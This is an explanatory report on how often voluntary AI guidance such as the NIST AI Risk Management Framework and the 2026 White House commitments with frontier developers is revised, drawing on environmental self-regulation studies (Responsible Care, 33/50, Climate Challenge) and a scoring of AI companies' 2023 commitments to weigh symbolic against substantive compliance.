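# How Frequent Revision of Voluntary AI Guidance Affects Organizational Compliance

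## Voluntary AI guidance and how often it changes

Voluntary AI guidance is published advice on developing, buying or running artificial intelligence responsibly. Organizations can ignore it without legal penalty. It includes frameworks, codes of practice, technical standards and signed commitments. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool might work through a government checklist, while the developer of a large language model might sign a pledge at the White House. Nearly all of these texts are less than ten years old, and their issuers have already revised many of them, some within a year of publication.

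When voluntary AI guidance is revised, organizations that followed the earlier version have to find out what changed, decide whether it matters to them and redo part of their work. But guidance that isn't revised goes out of date, and advice drafted in 2022 has little to offer a company that now lets AI agents operate its software. Researchers have hardly measured whether frequent revision of AI guidance discourages organizations from following it or just gives them more work. The closest evidence comes from fields with a longer record, such as payment-card security and corporate governance.

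### Who issues it, and how it differs from law

Governments issue much of the voluntary guidance on AI. In the United States, the main source is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and has no power to punish companies. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is typical in that it is voluntary, not tied to any industry, and meant for organizations of every size. Standards bodies also issue guidance. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organization should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify companies against it.

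The largest AI developers also each have their own safety framework, and three of them may soon have a shared one. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes a plan for a standards body without government oversight, which the three companies hope to launch by early 2027.

Voluntary guidance, unlike law, carries no penalty for noncompliance, but it can be tied to binding rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, while the duties it covers are binding under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code gets a recognized way to show that it meets those duties, and one that doesn't sign must show it some other way.

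Companies can also be under pressure to comply without a statute. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Gao (2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees the White House's 2026 arrangements as a soft compliance system. Ji argues that companies join voluntarily on paper but cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. That seems right for the few companies involved. Legal penalty is still a more usable dividing line between voluntary and mandatory guidance, because anyone can look up whether one exists.

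### The vocabulary of following a text that moves

Suppose an Australian retailer adopted its government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard in late 2024. If it says in a survey that it follows the standard, it counts toward *uptake*, the share of organizations that say they follow the guidance. Its answer could equally reflect *substantive compliance*, where staff follow the guidance in practice, or *symbolic compliance*, where the retailer claims to follow the guidance but has changed nothing. Researchers can't tell which from that answer alone.

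In October 2025 the Australian government replaced its Voluntary AI Safety Standard with new guidance. A *revision* is a new version that changes what the guidance asks for, so a corrected typo doesn't count. The *revision interval* is the time between one version and the next, and *adjustment time* is how long an organization needs to bring its practice into line with the new one. Some issuers set a *transition period*, during which they still accept the old version. The transition period matters mainly when a certifier, customer or regulator wants proof of compliance.

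Part of the retailer's spending keeps its value after the revision. Its list of the AI systems it uses is a *reusable investment*, equally useful under the old and new texts. A policy manual with one chapter for each numbered item in the 2024 standard is a *version-specific investment*, which the revision makes obsolete. Issuers can reduce this loss by publishing a *crosswalk*, a table that matches each requirement of one version or standard to its counterpart in another. They can also publish a *changelog*, which lists the changes between versions, or a *redline*, which is the full text with every change marked.

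*Hardening* occurs when some or all of a body of voluntary guidance becomes legally binding. A *safe harbour* is a rule that legally protects organizations that follow a named standard, which gives them a reason to follow it even though the law does not require them to.

### Four kinds of revision

The work a revision creates for an organization depends on the kind of revision. A clarifying revision explains what an existing requirement means. It is close to a correction of wording, but an organization that had understood the old text differently now has to change what it does. Revisions that only clarify are hard to find in AI guidance, perhaps because issuers who revise a text usually make other changes too.

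The closest example is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, a reference work that defines terms for other guidance to use. NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. Much of the draft is clarification, in the form of definitions, a glossary and an index that lets readers cite a particular attack precisely, but it also adds an index for attacks on AI agents.

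The same draft also replaces "AI", the term in NIST's earlier editions, with "SI", for super intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that "SI" is President Trump's preferred name for the technology and refers to AI broadly. The new term doesn't require organizations to change their behavior, but those that cite the taxonomy in their documents will have to update them because its number has changed from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102.

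Some revisions add requirements and leave the existing ones in place. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord that contained four promises and no dates. They agreed to deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Any work a signatory had started in October still counted.

A restructuring revision rearranges the requirements and may merge or drop some. The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) had ten "guardrails". The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) has six practices, which the centre's director presented as a streamlined version of the ten. The older standard stayed online with a notice that the new guidance "evolves" it, which leaves unclear whether a company still using the ten guardrails is out of date.

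A reversing revision withdraws an earlier recommendation. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its risk framework. This would take more than light editing, because the framework has a whole category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. An organization that worked through the framework line by line has probably built something based on that category, which is now due to be removed.

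### The NIST framework since 2021

NIST took eighteen months to write the framework. Its running timeline, *AI RMF Development* (2021), begins with a public request for information on 29 July 2021. NIST released a concept paper that December, a first draft for the March 2022 workshop and a second draft for the October workshop. It published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and the first complete edition of the Playbook, a companion with practical suggestions, on 30 March.

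The core of the framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the whole organization. The other three apply to particular AI systems and cover identifying their context and risks, assessing those risks, and acting on them. NIST divides each function into numbered categories and subcategories. Organizations tend to base their paperwork on that numbering, so restructuring the framework would disrupt them more than restructuring a less structured text would.

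In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, a companion document for systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks and attaches suggested actions to the subcategories of version 1.0, without changing the core text. An organization that ran no generative AI could ignore the profile, but one that had just deployed a chatbot had a long list of new suggestions to consider. One of the twelve risks, "information integrity", overlaps with the misinformation references that the Action Plan ordered removed a year later.

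NIST calls the framework a "living document" that it will review regularly, and the 2023 text expected a formal review with outside input no later than 2028. The July 2025 order to revise it came well before that date and from outside the agency. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress, and version 1.0 remained current. NIST also reportedly issued a concept note in April 2026 for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

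The framework's core has not changed since January 2023, which is a long time for AI guidance. But since July 2025, adopters have known that parts of it will be removed, without knowing when or what else will change at the same time. The interval between revisions doesn't measure this uncertainty.

### White House arrangements with frontier developers

The arrangements between the White House and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have changed fastest. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made promises to the Biden administration, including security testing before release and ways of marking AI-generated content. The Trump administration at first moved in the opposite direction. As Gao recounts, the president repealed Biden's order on safety testing within days of taking office in January 2025.

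Policy changed on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), developers would be able to ask the government whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

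Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) lists the protections that come with the access, including confidentiality and intellectual-property terms. In both law firms' summaries, the 30 days end with release to the trusted partners. Press accounts often describe them as ending with public release, which comes later.

The order also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, in a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary design but worried that the order was vague about how models and partners would be chosen.

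The government used compulsion before the voluntary framework was in place. According to Gao, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive in mid-June to make Anthropic take two models offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. Five Democratic senators complained to the White House that companies needed clear and transparent rules instead of shifting ad hoc directives.

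A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it, and some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The framework covers only closed models and exempts open ones, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

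Little else about the contents is public, because the White House shared the details only with the companies that attended. It had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework therefore does not fit neatly within the definition of voluntary guidance, which requires a published text. Officials could also rewrite it every month without outsiders knowing.

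The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026 is public. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Trump himself. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, is not among the signatories. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

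- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models breaking into systems by themselves
- an internal team with the authority to make sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
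- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the deal "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path toward self-regulation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", so the signatories expected further versions from the first day.

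The first one took 65 days. On 3 December the White House published dates for the promises, which Stan sets out. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order of the deadlines is also a bit odd, because the auditor is to be hired a month before the minimum standards are due.

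American guidance for frontier developers is revised less often than every two months. Strictly speaking, only the December deadlines revise an earlier text. The August framework carried out the June order and didn't replace it. The September commitment covers companies' internal controls, while the framework covers government access before release, so a signatory probably has to follow both. The difference between revising guidance and adding to it may matter little to the employees who do the work, since each arrangement brought new tasks.

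### How long the versions last

Other governments have revised their guidance at a steadier pace. Japan's economy and communications ministries first issued the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. Singapore has had a Model AI Governance Framework since 2019 and has added separate frameworks for generative AI and for agents. In China, a national cybersecurity standards committee issues the AI Safety Governance Framework. The table compares these with the American and Australian texts and lists three slower revision cycles at the bottom.

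| Guidance | Earlier version | Next version or addition | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, core text | 26 January 2023 | Revision in progress, August 2026 | Over 42 months, unfinished |
| NIST framework, with companions | 26 January 2023 | Generative AI Profile, July 2024 | 18 months |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | January 2024 | March 2025 | 14 months |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | March 2025 | Draft, 9 November 2026 | 20 months to the draft |
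| Australia, voluntary standard | 5 September 2024 | 21 October 2025 | 13 months |
| Japan, AI Guidelines for Business | April 2024 | Version 1.1, March 2025 | 11 months |
| Singapore, Model AI Governance Framework | January 2019 | Second edition, January 2020 | 12 months |
| Singapore, companion frameworks | Generative AI, May 2024 | Agents, January 2026 | 20 months |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | 12 months |
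| EU code for general-purpose AI | 10 July 2025 | First version | None |
| White House and frontier developers | July 2023 | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | 34 months |
| White House and frontier developers | 2 June 2026 | Framework final, 3 August 2026 | 62 days |
| White House and frontier developers | 3 August 2026 | Joint Commitment, 29 September 2026 | 57 days |
| Joint Commitment | 29 September 2026 | Deadlines, 3 December 2026 | 65 days |
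| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Review due by the end of 2028 | Up to 5 years |
| US bank guidance on model risk | April 2011 | Reportedly April 2026 | 15 years |
| NIST security handbook | 2006 | Draft, October 2026 | 20 years |

Four governments replaced a first version after eleven to thirteen months, a surprisingly narrow range, but these intervals may not be typical. A text published in 2024 cannot yet have a five-year revision interval, so a table of recent documents will always make revision look fast. First versions may also be replaced sooner than later ones. Singapore replaced its first edition within a year, then kept the second and covered generative AI and agents in separate documents.

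The measured frequency of revision also depends on what counts as a new version. NIST changed its guidance after 18 months if companion documents count, but the core text has not changed in three and a half years. The 18-month figure matters to a company with a chatbot, and the longer one to a company without a chatbot.

The slower cycles differ in how predictable they are. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, and its members then confirm it unchanged, revise it or withdraw it, so a company certified under the standard knows roughly when it might change. NIST's general handbook on information security, which is not about AI, had no such schedule. It dates from 2006, and NIST (2026) published the first draft revision in October, explaining that threats, regulation and its own other guidelines had changed substantially. The twenty-year gap looks more like neglect than stability.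 The new draft follows the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, so revising one text has led to revising another.

The bank guidance is the better example of a text that lasted. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued it in April 2011 to tell banks how to test and control the models they use for things like lending decisions. It defined a model broadly enough that banks could apply it to machine learning years later without a new version. But bank examiners may have done as much to make it last fifteen years, because they could adjust their expectations during ordinary supervision. Most organizations that follow AI guidance have no examiner, so they learn of a change in expectations only when the text changes.

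## Whether voluntary codes change practice

Revising guidance can disrupt an organization's practice only if the guidance had changed that practice. Most of the evidence on whether voluntary codes change practice comes from environmental programs. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so outsiders can check whether companies that signed a code went on to pollute less. Fairly often, they did no better than competitors that had not signed. The more encouraging results come mostly from codes with some outside check on the signatories.

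### Why organizations join

Some companies join voluntary codes to repair a reputation they share with their competitors. The American chemical industry's reputation suffered in the 1980s, above all after an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry figures in which favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between the companies, so accidents at some hurt the reputations of the well-run ones. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes, and required every member to adopt it. Jennifer Nash finds that American trade associations have environmental codes only in industries that citizens and the government distrust.

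Some companies join voluntary programs to head off a law. American electric utilities did this in Climate Challenge, a voluntary program on greenhouse gases that ran from 1995 to 2000, when the Clinton administration was considering tradable emission credits. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, quote the Department of Energy's website, where the department told utilities that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". The department added that early cuts might count as credit against later mandatory requirements, so a utility could gain from joining even if a law passed.

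Liability also matters, because a company that faces a lawsuit can point to a code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied a scheme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their toxic releases. They found that public recognition and the prospect of avoiding liability and compliance costs were strong incentives to take part. Although the EPA had told companies that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement, Innes and Sam (2008) count enforcement among the motives for joining, along with fear of boycotts.

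Customers can make a code nearly compulsory for a supplier by buying only from companies that follow it. Insurers can apply similar pressure by asking whether a company follows a standard before setting its premium.

A code's strictness also affects which companies it attracts. Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?*, pooled 127 studies of 23 programs. Strict programs attracted highly visible and profitable firms but put off firms that had experience with another program or a quality standard, perhaps because those firms already had something to show their customers.

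### Why joining need not change anything

Companies get nearly all of these rewards for joining. Nine months after Climate Challenge began, a nonprofit called the Council on Economic Priorities put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Joining would have removed that criticism, whatever the company then did about its emissions.

King and Lenox describe a code without checks as a potential "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn from the differences. Once every company has adopted the same code, they look alike. This attracts companies with something to hide, which economists call adverse selection. It also lets companies that have joined skimp on the work, which economists call moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation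 of environmental externalities*, adds free riding to the list, because a company can benefit from its industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they set standards for what companies should do, not for how much they could pollute. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" without naming a level, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

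Symbolic compliance isn't always cynical. A company that has written a policy and appointed someone to oversee it may sincerely believe it has followed the code.

### How a simple comparison misleads

Comparing organizations that joined a code with those that didn't may not show whether the code works, because the two groups usually differ before anyone joins.

Suppose a government publishes a voluntary code that asks companies to test AI systems before using them. There are 100 large companies and 100 small ones. Most of the large companies already have risk departments, and 70% of the large companies test their systems whatever the government recommends, compared with 20% of the small ones. Eighty large companies and 20 small ones join, and the code has no effect on how any of them work.

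| | Joined | Of these, test | Did not join | Of these, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Small companies | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All companies | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

Suppose companies that join a voluntary code test their systems twice as often as companies that don't, but companies of similar size test equally often whether or not they joined. In this example, the code has no effect and the overall difference comes from company size. A government that looked only at the overall difference would probably announce that its code was a success.

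The same error can also make a useful code look harmful. Suppose that small companies need the good publicity, so 80 of them join along with 20 large ones, and that the code raises testing by ten percentage points among those that join. Then 40 of the 100 joiners test their systems, compared with 60 of the 100 companies that stayed out.

Because firms choose whether to join a voluntary program, researchers can't know in advance whether the program will look better or worse than it is. In a draft called *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about Responsible Care. Firms that find pollution hard to cut may join to learn from other members, which makes the program look worse. Firms that were going to cut pollution anyway may join for the credit, which makes it look better.

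A manager's commitment to safety is harder to measure and allow for than company size. A fixed-effects model can help by comparing each company with itself before and after it joins a code, which cancels out whatever stays constant about the company. But only companies that join or leave during the study provide information about the code's effect, and there may be few of them.

Another remedy is an instrument, something that affects whether a company joins but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use the characteristics of a firm's other plants. In their illustration, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Responsible Care now costs Dow less, so Dow is more likely to join, and its Louisiana plant enters the program for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method fails if the New Jersey cleanup also makes it cheaper to cut pollution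 in Louisiana, for instance through shared technology. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for such effects, but their method still has to assume there are none.

### Codes without outside checks

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

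When King and Lenox switched to a fixed-effects model, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They therefore hesitate to say the program did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up improvement. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry in those years, so a member could truthfully have reported big cuts. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up. One explanation they offer is that the program drew public attention to the companies outside it.

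Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized this study because few plants had changed status and the figures for changes in output were very noisy. For example, a plant whose output had dropped by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their own results were worse for the program. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) applied their instruments to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Plants owned by participating firms raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year at the time, so the program set a participating plant back roughly four years. The earlier draft found an increase in only some versions of the model, so the size of the effect is less certain than the lack of improvement.

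King and Lenox had suggested that a pollution code could increase pollution by relieving outside pressure on member companies, which then make less effort.

The same program did better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation reduced accidents. This may be because accidents are expensive for the company and hard to hide, while a gradual rise in emissions is neither. If so, an organization can comply substantively with one part of a code and symbolically with another, and a yes-or-no survey question about uptake won't capture the difference.

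The evidence on the EPA's 33/50 program is more disputed. In 1991 the agency invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It measured both targets from 1988 levels, as Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains. Any cuts that companies made between 1988 and 1991, before the program existed, therefore counted toward the targets.

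Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participating chemical firms reduced their releases more than non-participants did, after allowing for differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) studied firms in 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited and concluded instead that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 came from an independent trend. Innes and Sam likewise report that the earlier effect disappears once the model allows for changes over time that affect all firms.

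Bi and Khanna (2012), however, found in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* that participants cut releases significantly faster, though the effect was smaller when they used data on which firms had joined instead of more detailed data. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe researchers on the two sides as arguing "with equal conviction". The 33/50 program probably had some effect at some plants, but one much smaller than the headline fall in emissions.

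There is better evidence that the EPA's voluntary program changed what plants did. In *Inducing pollution prevention adoption*, participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* follows about 12,000 plants up to 2013, long after the program ended in 1995. While the program ran, participants did more to avoid creating waste and more to recycle or treat it. Afterwards, only the additional recycling and treatment lasted, with a shift toward treatment. This is probably because treatment equipment stays in place once bought, while avoiding waste takes continued effort. Similarly, an AI inventory might outlast the guidance that prompted it, while a monthly review meeting might not.

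### Which signatories follow through

Averages for a whole program can hide large differences among its members. Climate Challenge is the best example, because utilities joined at different times. Some spent more than a year negotiating the terms with the Department of Energy and signed in March 1995 at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore. Others signed between late 1995 and the end of 1998. No utility faced a penalty for missing its commitments, and any could leave at any time.

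Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large utilities, which produced 61% of American electricity. They estimated how likely each one was to join a voluntary program early, join late or stay out, and used those estimates to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. Early joiners reduced their emissions more than non-participants, but late joiners and participants as a whole did not.

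The early joiners came from states with more political pressure on environmental issues, depended more on regulators, were more visible, and had already spent more on pollution control than the late joiners. Late joiners also had less reason to cut emissions. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that utilities had already committed to nearly half of the emission cuts the United States had pledged in 1992, so a utility that signed after that could expect nobody to notice if it contributed little. The early joiners might have cut emissions even without the program, and the statistical method reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

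Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked for similar differences among American industrial facilities that had promised to audit themselves for violations of environmental law. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Those with a poor compliance record, which regulators would most like to reform, were much less likely to keep it. Facilities also followed through more often when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because a company under threat promises whatever will make the threat go away. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

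Customers can do some of the monitoring of compliance. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified companies in China chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely the customers monitored them, and what the customers would do if they found a problem. Two companies with the same certificate could therefore follow the standard to quite different degrees.

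### Outside audits, sanctions and the threat of law

Even so, certification seems to help. ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's environmental impact, relies on outside auditors, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared certified and uncertified facilities among more than 3,000 that the US Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more, even after controlling for past emissions and compliance. In a companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without certification. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited monitoring and penalties. Other researchers' results on ISO 14001 have been uneven, so this is moderate evidence that even weak audits help.

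A stronger threat of government enforcement backs self-regulation in the American nuclear industry, where plant operators run their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who considers the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its own assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees calls the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had few companies and limited competition, which may have contributed to the institute's success.

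In 2005 Responsible Care too began requiring all participants to get independent certification, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes. The discouraging estimates of its effect on pollution therefore apply to the version without outside audits. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that effective programs rely on impartial checks of compliance and on either the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups. He also thinks they need a forum where members can negotiate new rules as the program changes.

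England's Public Health Responsibility Deal had almost none of this. The government launched it in 2011 as a partnership with food and alcohol companies and others on diet, drinking, exercise and health at work. Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", in a statement quoted in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*. Many organizations signed up, with 776 partners by June 2015 according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*.

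Six health organizations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol pledges in the Public Health Responsibility Deal. They objected to the industry's conflicts of interest, the weakness of the measures and the lack of clarity about enforcement, according to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats in the Deal's main group. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2018) found that partners preferred pledges to inform consumers over measures more likely to change what people bought, such as limits on marketing. Most of the pledges were therefore unlikely to do much for health. The problem began with the content of the pledges, because a company could comply substantively with a weak one and still achieve very little.

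The evaluators also had to account for companies pledging what they already did. In *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) asked separately whether each measure proposed in the exercise pledges works and whether the Deal had prompted anything that would not have happened anyway. According to *How commerce influences health and oral health* (2026), Knai and colleagues later concluded that the Deal as a whole had not met its objectives. The UK's salt targets have a longer and better record, but they belong with the evidence on revised codes.

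Companies also have to believe both the threat of a law and the government's promise to hold off if they cooperate. In 1995 German industry associations agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, and in return the government signaled that it would not introduce an energy tax. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compares such deals in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and France. Firms carried them out where regulators could credibly commit to their objectives, which was harder where many institutions shared power over policy.

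Reviews that pool many studies mostly support the case for outside checks. An early one, by Darnall and Sides, combined nine studies covering more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants improved more than participants. In Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008), Darnall partly blames weak goals and says that non-participants may have set harder ones. In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programs and found that the rigor of a program's rules and oversight determined whether its participants' environmental performance improved.

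This is the best single piece of evidence that design matters, but selection may explain some of the apparent benefit of strictness. Tashman and colleagues, an overlapping team, had already shown that strict programs attract visible and profitable firms, which might have improved more anyway. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, find that the most effective programs depend on community pressure and a background threat of regulation, and that even those usually have small effects. They see voluntary programs as at best a modest supplement to regulation.

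### How far this carries over to AI

The environmental studies depended on unusually good data. King and Lenox point out that they were studying one of the most measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of those industries, because it has no equivalent of factories reporting the same chemicals in the same units every year. Researchers who study whether AI companies keep their promises rely largely on what the companies publish, which makes symbolic compliance harder to detect. Findings of high uptake of AI guidance therefore deserve more suspicion.

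Most organizations that adopt NIST's risk framework resemble the early Responsible Care members. The framework describes processes but sets no level of performance, and nobody certifies adopters or expels them. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to ISO 14001, so it is reasonable to guess that adopting it leads to modest but real change. The guess is uncertain because an auditor can check an AI management system without learning much about how the AI behaves.

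The frontier developers look more like the nuclear operators. There are few of them, the US government has already shown that it can force a model offline, and they have promised to hire outside auditors. But they compete fiercely, choose those auditors themselves and face no announced penalty for breaking the promise. King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need sanctions from "informed outsiders", but so far the auditors can at most provide information, not impose sanctions.

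None of these comparisons between joiners and non-joiners measures what happens when a code changes, but they do suggest that frequent revision mostly burdens the organizations that took the guidance seriously. An organization that has rebuilt its testing around the old version has to redo some of that work, while one that complies symbolically can respond by changing a web page.

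## How far companies keep voluntary AI commitments

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had published evidence of keeping about half of them. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed a later set in Seoul published a document they had promised, which was the easiest of those commitments to keep. A high share of ordinary businesses report using AI guidance, but many of those that claim to follow a standard have adopted few of its practices.

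### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies had made eight commitments: to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

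Most of the wording in the commitments is too vague to score directly, so the researchers turned 30 phrases from it into yes-or-no questions. For example, the commitment on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) became three questions about whether the company stores the weights securely, has a program for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Leaks and press reports didn't count.

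Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on about 76%, which isn't very high, since two people answering at random would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

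The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Early joiners also did better in Climate Challenge, the American electric utilities' program, and the reason is uncertain in both cases. Both groups of AI companies had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

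The scores can't show whether signing had any effect. The researchers looked for actions going back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for work done before it signed, much as cuts made before the 33/50 program began counted toward its targets. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would presumably do anyway to sell them. The 53% is best read as the share of promised behavior that outsiders could see at the end of 2024.

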